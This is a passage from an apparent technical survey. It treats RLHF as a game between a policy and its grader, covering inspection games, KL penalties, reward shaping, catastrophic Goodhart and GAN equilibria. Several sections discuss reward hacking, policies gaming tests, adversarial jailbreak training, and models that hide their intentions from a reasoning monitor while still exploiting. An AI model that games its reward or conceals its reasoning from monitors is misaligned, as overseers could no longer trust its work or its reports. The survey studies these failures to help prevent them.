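The fourth row shows the results of using the hacker's discoveries without the auditor, so the difference between the last two rows suggests that the auditor adds something beyond better data. But the policy still games the tests almost five times as often as before RLHF.

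The logarithm of the gated reward is $\log R+\gamma\log A$, so it rewards the new policy for evading the frozen auditor much as the hacker's payoff did, and the auditor can no longer respond. This makes it doubtful that the auditor will remain reliable, as Beigi and colleagues expect. They reason that it has already faced a hacker trying to evade it, and that ordinary training applies milder pressure. As with a frozen verifier, developers should first attack the auditor with a new hacker that trains for longer than the policy will. The auditor is also weak on unfamiliar exploits. Auditors trained on sycophancy or excessive length scored only 0.58 and 0.55, respectively, at detecting gamed code, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

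### Payoffs for training and certifying a policy

Safety training often pits the policy against an attacker that writes prompts. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) makes this game zero-sum and adds a bonus for varied prompts, without which the attacker could settle on a single one. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against zero-sum payoffs. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning, and the defender answers. The defender should help with harmless requests and offer a safe alternative to harmful ones. For a harmful request, the payoffs are roughly these:

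| Defender's answer | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe alternative** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Harmful help** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Gibberish** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A zero-sum attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is easier than obtaining harmful help and teaches the defender little about safety. The AdvGame attacker instead has to make a harmful request look harmless. For harmless requests, the payoffs are reversed, and the attacker has to make the defender withhold help.

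The resulting defenders were much safer. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three benchmarks. Self-RedTeam is an earlier zero-sum method in which one model plays both roles.

| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| **Self-RedTeam** | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| **AdvGame, judge gives scores** | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
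| **AdvGame, judge compares pairs** | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| **The same, with an untrained attacker** | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |

The payoffs explain only part of the improvement. The third row is the closest match to Self-RedTeam, but it differs in both the payoffs and the use of separate models. On two of the three benchmarks, moving from scores to comparisons helped more than those two changes did. The safer models were also less helpful. The drop was small for Qwen, but a Llama model's rate of helping with harmless but suspicious-looking requests fell from 99% to 70%.

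In the game that Paulus and colleagues study, the defender sees only the attacker's rewritten prompt, not the original request. If the attacker can give harmful and harmless requests similar wording, the defender's best answer to a prompt depends on how often each kind of request produces it, and therefore on the attacker's strategy. Paulus and colleagues say that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium because the best answer doesn't depend on that strategy, as would be the case if the defender knew the original request.

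A zero-sum adversary is the right choice for certifying a finished policy, because its best payoff measures the policy's worst case. The worst-case methods described earlier rely on this, with an adversary that chooses from a fixed set of rewards. But the guarantee requires the adversary's actual best response, which a trained attacker may not find. AdvGame's own attacker, with ten attempts per request, succeeded against the Qwen defender on 11% of HarmBench requests. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for attack strings, succeeded on 25%, slightly more than the 23% it achieved against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues designed their defense for readable attacks, so GCG's higher success rate is unsurprising, but it shows that the 11% figure understates the defender's worst-case failure rate.

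### Exploits that become harder to see

A grader that keeps adapting may lead the policy to hide its exploitation instead of ending it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that the two sides may "converge on a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". Their clearest example comes from Baker and colleagues, whose monitor was good at catching exploits by reading coding models' written reasoning. When training began to reward the models for satisfying the monitor, some stopped mentioning their intentions but kept using exploits.

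The payoffs in such a game can't show whether the hacker has learned to write good responses or its exploits have become undetectable. Suppose an auditor receives equal numbers of good human-approved responses and responses from a hacker, and can no longer tell them apart. It gives every response a probability of one half, so its loss is the same in both cases, and making better use of the same evidence would not help. In Beigi and colleagues' system, the evidence is the reward model's activations, so no auditor could detect an exploit that produces the same activations as good work. They acknowledge that their method may also miss failures that originate in the preference data.

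Wang and colleagues conclude that the loop needs human data from outside the loop. Labeling only the responses that graders disagree on isn't enough, because graders with the same blind spot will agree. Developers also need people to check a random sample of the policy's high-scoring responses. Finding exploits this way takes far fewer labels than searching the reference policy's responses, where exploits are rare, because training makes a successful exploit common. If one in ten high-scoring responses is an exploit, 29 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one. The checkers must still recognize the exploit, which is harder if training has also rewarded the policy for looking honest.

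## What changes when a KL penalty keeps the policy from fully best-responding?

In most of the games so far, the policy maximizes its reward, but RLHF normally adds a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalized policy favors higher-scoring responses but still produces lower-scoring ones, including any exploits that the reference policy already produced. When the grader leads, its best commitment can therefore be quite different from its best commitment against a policy that fully best-responds.

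### The penalized policy as a quantal response

For a single prompt, define

$$\pi_r(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\tau}.$$

Rearranging the usual training objective gives

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tau\log Z-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_r).$$

The policy can't affect $\tau\log Z$, and the last term is zero only when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the one best policy. The odds between two responses are then

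$$\frac{\pi_r(a)}{\pi_r(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\tau}.$$

Each lead of $\tau$ in the score multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7.

Economists use nearly the same formula to model people who usually, but not always, choose their best option. In a logit *quantal response*, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is the action's payoff and $\lambda$ measures how reliably the player picks better actions. A KL-penalized policy with a uniform reference follows this rule with $\lambda=1/\tau$. A non-uniform reference adds a fixed bias of $\tau\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to each payoff.

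McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) built a solution concept on this rule in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player responds softly to the other's actual strategy, which is itself a soft response. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists and that, in the logit version, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink.

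Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, objected that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behavior in any normal-form game unless the theorist restricts the form of the errors. The objection has less force for a trained policy, because the KL penalty determines the form of the errors and developers choose both $\tau$ and the reference policy. But if training stops well short of $\pi_r$, developers no longer know how soft the policy's response is, which they need to know to design a grader that leads.

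### Auditing a soft policy

In the inspection game, the grader audits with probability $p$. Honest work pays the policy 1 and exploiting pays $2-2p$. With a uniform reference and $\tau=0.2$, the policy exploits with probability

$$q(p)=\frac{e^{(2-2p)/0.2}}{e^{1/0.2}+e^{(2-2p)/0.2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{10p-5}}.$$

The grader's side expects

$$p\,(3-2q)+(1-p)(4-4q)=4-p-q\,(4-2p).$$

Since $q$ falls at the rate $10\,q(1-q)$ as $p$ rises, the best commitment satisfies

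$$10\,q(1-q)(4-2p)=1-2q.$$

The left side is what a little more auditing gains by deterring exploits. The right side is the cost of that extra auditing minus the value of the exploits it catches. The two are equal at $p\approx0.82$, where the policy exploits about 4% of the time and the grader's side gets a payoff of 3.09.

| Audit rate | Policy exploits (exact best response) | Policy exploits (soft response) | Grader's payoff (soft response) |
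|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | Indifferent | 50% | 2.00 |
| **51%** | 0% | 48% | 2.07 |
| **60%** | 0% | 27% | 2.65 |
| **82%** | 0% | 4% | 3.09 |
| **100%** | 0% | 0.7% | 2.99 |

Auditing 51% of the time was enough against an exact best-responder, but it has almost no effect on the soft policy. Even constant auditing leaves a few exploits.

The KL penalty does remove the problem of ties. The policy has only one response to each commitment, so the grader no longer has to choose between optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about ties. If two behaviors earn the same reward, the policy keeps the ratio between them that it inherited from the reference policy. For example, suppose an exploit looks like honest work even to an auditor. If the reference policy produces one such exploit for every 100 honest answers, so does the trained policy. This ratio stays unchanged at every audit rate and every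 $\tau$, so the grader can't reduce it.

Without commitment, the grader best-responds, so it mixes light checks and audits only if the policy exploits exactly half the time. With a uniform reference policy, the grader therefore audits half the work and the policy exploits half the time, just as they would without the KL penalty. If the reference policy instead exploits only 1% of the time, the grader audits just 4% of the work, but the policy still exploits half the time.

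### Why an accurate reward may not be the best reward

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, studied a leader that knows the user's utility $U$ and chooses a reward for a KL-penalized follower. They found that using $U$ itself as the reward is a poor choice if the reference policy is biased.

Their example is a political question to which the reference policy gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. The KL penalty has weight $\tau=1$. If the reward equals the user's utility, the odds of the neutral answer rise by a factor of $e$, so it appears 23% of the time and the user's average utility is 1.23. If the reward is instead 0 for the left-leaning answer and 3 for the neutral one, the neutral answer appears 69% of the time and average utility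 rises to 1.69.

The better reward is deliberately set to three times the user's real preference to offset the KL penalty, which keeps the follower close to the reference policy. With only two answers, this has exactly the same effect as giving the follower the true utility and dividing $\tau$ by three.

With more answers, the best reward is more than a rescaling. Wang and colleagues require rewards to lie between 0 and a bound $B$, since otherwise the leader would exaggerate without limit. They proved that the best such reward has only two levels:

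$$r^*(y)=\begin{cases}B&\text{if }U(y)>m^*\\0&\text{if }U(y)<m^*\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\qquad m^*=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{r^*}}[U(y)].$$

A response exactly at the threshold may get any reward in the range. The proof looks at what happens when the leader raises one response's reward slightly. By the formula for $\pi_r$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r(y)}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_r}[U]=\frac{1}{\tau}\,\pi_r(y)\,\big(U(y)-\mathbb E_{\pi_r}[U]\big).$$

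Raising a response's reward helps if the response is better than the policy's current average and hurts if it is worse. Every response above this threshold should therefore get the maximum reward, and every response below it the minimum. But the average depends on the reward, so the threshold must equal the average utility of the policy trained with that threshold. Exactly one value satisfies this condition, and it can be found by bisection.

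Suppose the reference policy's answers are poor 60% of the time, acceptable 35% and excellent 5%, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Let $\tau=1$ and $B=2$. Using the true utility as the reward raises average utility from 0.45 to 0.88. Rewarding only excellent answers raises it to just 0.83 because they are so rare. The best reward gives 2 to both acceptable and excellent answers and raises the average to 0.94. This average is also the threshold, and it correctly falls between the utilities of poor and acceptable answers.

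This reward is now the same for excellent and acceptable answers, which makes it hackable in Skalse and colleagues' strict sense. A policy that writes excellent answers 90% of the time and poor ones otherwise has an average reward and true value of 1.8. Switching to acceptable answers every time raises the reward to 2 but lowers the true value to 1.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on decoding, where a reward steers the choice of each token and the model's weights don't change. They replaced the hard threshold with a smooth curve because, in practice, a tiny change in score could flip a reward at the threshold. Across six comparisons with 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models, shaping raised the average score by 0.10 to 0.32 points over the unshaped reward. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model also improved.

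The "user's utility" in these tests is the score of a learned reward model, so the gains mainly show that shaping optimizes that model well. Scores from a second reward model also rose in all three cross-checks, though in one only from −4.58 to −4.52. GPT-4 rated the shaped answers as better than or equal to the unshaped ones 67% of the time on average. That figure includes ties, so if a third of the comparisons were ties, the two methods would have won about equally often.

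The experiments also depart from the theorem in how they weight answers above the threshold. In theory, these answers get a weight of $e^{B/\tau}$, which can be in the thousands. Wang and colleagues capped the weight at 2 for numerical stability, which lowers the threshold whenever the theoretical weight exceeds 2.

### Can softness protect against a wrong reward?

A leader that knows the true utility prefers a follower that comes closer to fully best-responding. But if the reward is wrong, designers may need a follower that doesn't fully optimize it.

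*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of this in self-play. Two players each adjust one number in a game that stands in for Nash learning. They train on a wrong payoff function, whose equilibrium is at $(0,1)$, while the equilibrium under the true payoffs is at $(-0.2,0.6)$. Without a penalty, self-play moves toward the wrong equilibrium. A well-chosen penalty for leaving the starting point stops it earlier, near the true equilibrium.

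The example works because the true equilibrium lies between the starting point and the wrong equilibrium. Tang and colleagues consider this typical because they think errors in a preference model are usually unrelated to the reference policy. But if the wrong equilibrium lay between the starting point and the true one, a penalty would hold the players back from both.

Their language-model results are more persuasive. They ran self-play preference optimization, which has no penalty for leaving the reference policy, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 29% in the third round and fell to 23% by the eighth. By the ninth, its responses were nearly twice as long as in the first. Adding a mixture of forward and reverse KL penalties raised the third-round win rate to 35%. The unpenalized method peaked in that round, so the penalty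 did more than prevent the later decline.

How much a KL penalty protects against an exploit depends on how rare the exploit is and how much the reward model overrates it. The reward model from the fourth view scores good answers 1, empty answers 0 and exploits 2. If half of the reference policy's answers are good and one in 10,000 is an exploit with a true utility of −5, exploits start out 5,000 times rarer than good answers. Because they score one point higher, they become more common than good answers once $e^{1/\tau}$ exceeds 5,000, which happens when $\tau$ falls below about 0.12. The policy's true utility is 0.93 at $\tau=0.3$, 0.82 at $\tau=0.2$ and −3.9 at $\tau=0.1$.

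A bound on the reward gives a more general guarantee. If all rewards lie between 0 and $B$, then $Z$ is at least 1, so

$$\pi_r(y)\;\le\;e^{B/\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

An exploit can become at most $e^{B/\tau}$ times as common as it was, however badly the grader overrates it. For decoding one token at a time, Wang and colleagues proved that the KL divergence is at most $TB/\tau$ for a response of $T$ tokens. That bound is very loose. With 128 tokens, $B=10$ and $\tau=2$, it allows a divergence of 640, enough to make almost any response common. Their experiments support capping more convincingly than the bound does. With uncapped rewards and a large $1/\tau$, the average score rose, but the share of steered answers that GPT-4 rated as good as or better than the unsteered model's fell below 40%. A tight cap on each token's score prevented this.

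Combining a cap with a threshold can either remove an exploit's advantage or make it much worse. Here is what happens if a leader applies the optimal shaping to the faulty scores above, with $\tau=0.2$:

| Reward given to the policy | Share of exploits | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| **The faulty scores, unshaped** | 2.9% | 0.82 |
| **Two-level reward, bound of 1** | 0.02% | 0.99 |
| **Two-level reward, bound of 2** | 69% | −3.28 |

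With the lower bound, good answers and exploits both clear the threshold and get the same reward, so the exploit's extra point has no effect. With the higher bound, the leader can make the exploit so common that the average score exceeds 1. Good answers then fall below the threshold, and the leader rewards only exploits. A leader that optimizes a wrong estimate of utility will use the KL formula to choose rewards that overcome the KL penalty, even though that penalty was protecting the designers.

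### Large errors at almost no KL cost

A KL penalty protects against an exploit only if making the exploit common costs more than it earns. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail completely. Their condition is that the reward is *heavy-tailed* under the reference policy, meaning that the chance of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. If so, and the average score is finite, then for every target score $M$ and every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a policy with

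$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]>M\qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})<\varepsilon.$$

The construction raises the probability of responses that score above some very high $t$ to $c/t$. These responses add at least about $c$ to the average score, and the KL divergence is roughly $(c/t)$ times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. If the scores are heavy-tailed, that logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ grows.

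Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and the policy raises it to $1/t$:

| $t$ | Chance under the reference policy | Chance under the new policy | Gain in average score | KL divergence | $\chi^2$ divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 100 |
| **10,000** | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.002 | 10,000 |
| **1,000,000** | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 1 in a million | 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |

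Making the final probability ten times larger would make the gain ten times larger, and the KL divergence would still go to zero as $t$ grows. If the initial probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 1 however large $t$ was.

When true utility has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference can improve true utility by only a vanishing amount, so almost all of its extra score comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

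The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With a heavy tail, $Z$ is infinite and there is no best policy. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely drive both the score and the divergence upward, and true utility might then rise too. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its scores can look heavy-tailed over a wide range but can't be strictly heavy-tailed.

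The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. Starling 7B's scores on 16,000 text sequences generated by a Llama model were close to normally distributed. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by 13.35 and the average score by only about 0.02. A better search might find a more serious exploit, but they found no sign of the kind in the theorem, which greatly raises the score with little KL divergence.

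If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, true utility rises exactly as it would without any error. The score is $r=U+X$, where $U$ is true utility and $X$ is the error, so the policy's weighting splits into two factors, $e^{U/\tau}\,e^{X/\tau}$. Because $U$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor has no effect on how often the policy produces each level of $U$. Kwa and colleagues proved that true utility grows without limit as $\tau$ falls, provided that it has no upper bound.

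Independence is a lot to ask, and they concede that real reward models seem to violate it. In their counterexample, $U$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The error has mean 0 and variance 4 for middling responses, those with $U$ between −1 and 1, and is zero for the rest. Nearly all extreme scores then come from middling responses with lucky errors, so selecting ever more strictly for high scores stops improving true utility. (They give its limit as 0. It is actually 1, because a slightly better middling response needs slightly less luck.)

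One remedy is to penalize $\chi^2$ divergence, or its square root, as Laidlaw and colleagues do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an error with standard deviation $s$ under the reference policy can raise a policy's average score by at most $s\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The last column of the table shows the $\chi^2$ penalty rising as the KL penalty vanishes. This protection requires $s$ to be finite. If the chance of a score above $t$ fell only as $1/t^{1.5}$, the $\chi^2$ penalty would vanish as well.

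The choice between KL and $\chi^2$ penalties may not matter much in ordinary conditions. Tang and colleagues tried both in self-play, and a separate reward model scored the $\chi^2$ version 0.713 overall, compared with 0.718 for KL and 0.716 for no penalty. They used only one strength of the $\chi^2$ penalty and clipped its gradients for stability, so this is a weak test of how it handles extreme errors.

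Bounding the reward also removes heavy tails, but it can create a new error if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. In Kwa and colleagues' example, clipping a stock-trading system's rewards removes any incentive to make its largest gains larger or its largest losses smaller.

### A unique equilibrium that moves with the penalty

Horwitz and colleagues identify the unique solution of penalized Nash learning as a quantal response equilibrium. For each prompt it satisfies

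$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathcal P(y\succ\pi^*)/\tau}.$$

The earlier uniqueness proof doesn't assume that $\mathcal P$ is right, so the unique equilibrium can still favor a bad response. Suppose the only two options are a good response and the padded one that the preference model wrongly favors 60% of the time, and the reference policy pads 1% of the time. The padded response's win rate is 10 percentage points higher whichever response the rival gives, so its equilibrium odds are its reference odds multiplied by $e^{0.1/\tau}$. With the same flawed preference model, the equilibrium policy pads 2.7% of the time at $\tau=0.1$, 60% at $\tau=0.02$, and 99.6% at $\tau=0.01$.

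The penalty thus hides a bad reward without fixing it, which becomes a problem if someone later optimizes the policy harder. In the inspection game with $\tau=0.2$ and a reference policy that exploits 1% of the time, the grader's best commitment is to audit only 39% of the time. Exploiting then has a higher expected reward than honesty (1.22 versus 1), but the policy stays mostly honest and the grader's side gets a payoff of 3.52, slightly more than it could get against an exact best-responder. The table compares this grader with one that audits 51% of the time when developers lower $\tau$ without changing either audit rate.

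| $\tau$ | Exploits (39% audits) | Grader's payoff (39% audits) | Exploits (51% audits) | Grader's payoff (51% audits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 3% | 3.52 | 0.9% | 3.46 |
| **0.1** | 8% | 3.34 | 0.8% | 3.47 |
| **0.05** | 45% | 2.16 | 0.7% | 3.47 |
| **0.02** | 99.8% | 0.40 | 0.4% | 3.48 |

The first grader depends on a penalty that may not last. The second is 0.06 worse at the original setting, but harder optimization improves its results because it rewards honest work more than exploitation.

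Threshold shaping has the same weakness even when the utility estimate is perfect. In the example with poor, acceptable and excellent answers, halving $\tau$ while keeping the shaped reward gives an average utility of 1.09. The true utility, which was the worse reward at the original $\tau$, now gives 1.36, and a recomputed threshold that rewards only excellent answers gives 1.58. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the old shaped reward levels off at 1.125 because it scores acceptable and excellent answers the same, while the true utility leads the policy to write excellent answers every time.

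## Do these equilibria exist, and does training find them?

Most of the theorems so far treat a policy as a table of probabilities, one for each possible response. Real policies and graders are neural networks trained with small gradient steps, and a game between networks may have no equilibrium, or one that training never reaches. Researchers have studied these problems most closely in *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), where a generator produces artificial data, such as images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real data. The generator corresponds to the policy and the discriminator to the grader.

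### The equilibrium with unlimited capacity

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the game with the payoff

$$V(G,D)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(y)]+\mathbb E_{y\sim p_G}[\log(1-D(y))],$$

which the discriminator maximizes and the generator minimizes. $D(y)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to $y$ being real. Against a fixed generator, the best discriminator is $D^*=p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_G)$, and substituting it gives

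$$\max_D V(G,D)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_G).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The generator therefore does best by matching the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every input.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches the equilibrium, provided that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator's distribution changes in small enough steps. For a fixed discriminator, the payoff is linear in $p_G$, so the maximum over discriminators is convex in $p_G$ and every local minimum is global. But training adjusts the generator's parameters rather than its distribution directly, and the payoff isn't convex in the parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that real networks lack this guarantee.

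Even the ideal equilibrium leaves developers without a usable grader. A discriminator that always returns one half gives every output the same reward, so if developers froze it and kept training, the reward would not keep the generator at the equilibrium. Like the reward at the Nash equilibrium of the inspection game, the frozen reward is technically unhackable, but only because it is constant.

### Errors that the grader cannot represent

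Real discriminators have limited capacity. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, measured the difference between two distributions by what a given class $\mathcal F$ of discriminators can detect. In its simplest form, this distance is

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E_\mu[D]-\mathbb E_\nu[D]\big|.$$

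Arora and colleagues proved that, with high probability, no discriminator with $p$ parameters can separate a random sample of on the order of $(p/\varepsilon^2)\log(p/\varepsilon)$ real examples from the full distribution by more than $\varepsilon$. A generator that memorizes the sample and repeats its examples at random is therefore just as hard to distinguish from the real data, however varied the data are. Giving the discriminator more real data doesn't help, because the limit is its capacity.

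They also proved that an approximate equilibrium exists for any target distribution. If a generator can produce any single example, a mixture of roughly that many generators is in approximate equilibrium with a discriminator that always outputs one half. A single network with on the order of $p^2$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can implement this mixture. So the existence of an equilibrium is not evidence that the generator has learned the distribution. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a small distance may mean that the generator matches the data or that the discriminators are too weak to detect the difference.

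The memorization result matters less for large reward models. With a billion parameters and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is ten trillion examples, so the theorem doesn't imply that a reward model of this size would fail to detect a policy with a few stock answers. Errors that the reward model can't represent at all are a more serious problem.

Suppose the evidence is strong for half of all questions and weak for the rest. A good answer sounds confident when the evidence is strong and tentative when it is weak, and the policy does the reverse. The grader is trained to score good answers above the policy's. Its score is $ac+be+k$, where $c=1$ for a confident answer, $e=1$ for strong evidence, and the grader chooses $a$, $b$ and $k$. Half of the answers in each set are confident, so both sets average $a/2+b/2+k$ whatever the grader chooses. A constant score is therefore a best response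 for the grader, and the policy cannot improve its score against a constant score. This is a Nash equilibrium with a duality gap of zero, even though the policy's confidence is wrong in every answer. More examples would not help the grader, but adding a term in $c\cdot e$ would let it distinguish the two sets, since $c\cdot e$ averages one half for good answers and zero for the policy's.

In general, a limited grader of this kind can be at equilibrium with any policy for which $d_{\mathcal F}(\pi,\pi_{\text{good}})=0$. On average, such a policy matches good work in every respect the grader can represent, but it can be arbitrarily bad in all others.

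### Games with no Nash equilibrium

An exact equilibrium may not exist if the generator can't reproduce the data. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved this for several standard GANs when the data are normally distributed and the generator's output cannot be as spread out as the data.

One of their cases is easy to work through in one dimension. The real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator produces a normal distribution with any mean $u$ and a standard deviation of at most 1. The discriminator is a quadratic curve, and the payoff is its estimate of a Wasserstein distance, which is the cost of moving the generated data onto the real data. The best generator has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the real data are more spread out, the best discriminator against it is $D(x)=x^2/4$, which scores points higher the further they are from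 zero. If the generator then shifts its mean to $u$,

$$\text{distance measured by the frozen discriminator}=\tfrac12-\tfrac12u^2,\qquad \text{true distance}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12u^2.$$

Shifting the mean to 3 lowers the measured distance from 0.5 to −4 while the true distance rises from 0.5 to 5. The same thing happens at every other mean, because the real data are always more spread out and the best discriminator always gives higher scores to more distant samples. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. The duality gap is infinite at the best generator, even though that is the solution designers want.

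Farnia and Ozdaglar also show that the reverse case has an equilibrium. If the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, the best discriminator gives higher scores to points near the center, and the best generator cannot improve its objective by changing.

To describe solutions like the best generator above, they let the discriminator adapt a little before the payoff counts:

$$V_\lambda^{\text{prox}}(G,D)=\max_{\tilde D}\;V(G,\tilde D)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\tilde D-D\|^2.$$

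A *proximal equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this modified game. If $\lambda$ is infinite, the discriminator can't adapt, and the definition reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium. If $\lambda=0$, it adapts fully, which gives the Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator leading. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes the values in between as a spectrum. Farnia and Ozdaglar measure changes to the discriminator by the average squared change in its slope over the real data. With that measure, a small shift $u$ in the example changes the generator's loss from $\tfrac12$ to about

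$$\tfrac12+\frac{2-\lambda}{2(2+\lambda)}\,u^2.$$

The best generator is therefore a proximal equilibrium when $\lambda$ is at most 2. When $\lambda$ is larger, the discriminator adapts too little to stop the generator from benefiting from the shift.

Farnia and Ozdaglar tested whether trained GANs were at Nash equilibria. They trained three kinds of GAN on two image datasets for 200,000 steps, then froze each discriminator and kept training the generator. In all six cases the generator's objective fell quickly while its images lost all their quality, so even successful GAN training had produced a discriminator that could be hacked as soon as it was frozen. When they let the discriminator adapt with $\lambda=0.1$, the objective barely changed and the images stayed good. These models were small by today's standards, but developers do much the same thing when they stop updating a grader and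 keep training the policy against it.

The test can't distinguish a GAN that has settled at a non-Nash point from one whose players are still circling. More directly, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) found in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* that ordinary GAN training can converge to Stackelberg equilibria that are not Nash equilibria, and that both networks perform well there.

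### Why gradient steps can spiral

Training can also miss a Nash equilibrium that does exist. Let $x$ be how much longer the policy's answers are than some neutral length, and let $y$ be the grader's penalty per unit of extra length. Either can be negative. The policy wants to lower $f(x,y)=xy$ and the grader wants to raise it, so the only Nash equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time,

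$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t,$$
$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

The distance from equilibrium grows at every step. When answers are too long, the grader raises the penalty. The policy shortens its answers, but the penalty stays positive until they are too short, and the process repeats in the other direction with a wider swing. With a step size of $\eta=0.1$, one full cycle takes about 63 steps. A smaller step size slows the outward drift but never reverses it.

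| Method, starting at distance 1 with $\eta=0.1$ | Change in squared distance per step | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous steps** | $\times\,(1+\eta^2)$ | 145 |
| **Alternating steps** | Varies around the cycle | About 1 |
| **Look-ahead steps** | $\times\,(1-\eta^2+\eta^4)$ | 0.007 |
| **Simultaneous, with penalties of $\tau=0.1$** | $\times\,[(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2]$ | 0.007 |

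Zhou, Fazel and Du adapted the look-ahead method for Nash learning. The last row adds penalties of $\tfrac{\tau}{2}x^2$ for the policy and $\tfrac{\tau}{2}y^2$ for the grader, which damp the spiral much as the KL penalty does in Nash-MD. Here the penalties pull towards the equilibrium itself. A penalty that pulled towards another reference point would also stop the spiral but would move the equilibrium.

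If developers stop training partway around the cycle, the result depends on where they stop. Any frozen grader with $y\ne0$ rewards either the longest possible answers or the shortest. The equilibrium grader has $y=0$, so its reward doesn't depend on length.

### Solutions that are stable only while the grader learns

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for GANs, because the generator in effect moves first. They give $\sin(x+y)$ as a simple payoff with no Nash equilibrium, even a local one. Wherever its slope is zero, the function is at a peak or a trough in both variables, so one player can gain by moving. A Stackelberg solution always exists if the payoff is continuous and the players choose from closed, bounded sets.

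Its local version is a *local minimax point*, where the first player can't gain from a small move once the second player has made its best small reply. When each player has one variable and $f_{yy}<0$, a point with zero slope qualifies if

$$f_{xx}-\frac{f_{xy}^2}{f_{yy}}>0,$$

whereas a strict local Nash equilibrium requires $f_{xx}>0$. Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference with $f=-x^2+5xy-y^2$. If $y$ stays at zero, the first player's loss is $-x^2$, so it gains by moving in either direction. If the second player replies with its best response, $y=2.5x$, the loss is $5.25x^2$ and any move is a mistake. The origin is a local minimax point but not a Nash equilibrium.

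Whether training settles there depends on the learning rates. Let the second player learn $\gamma$ times as fast as the first. For very small steps, the players follow

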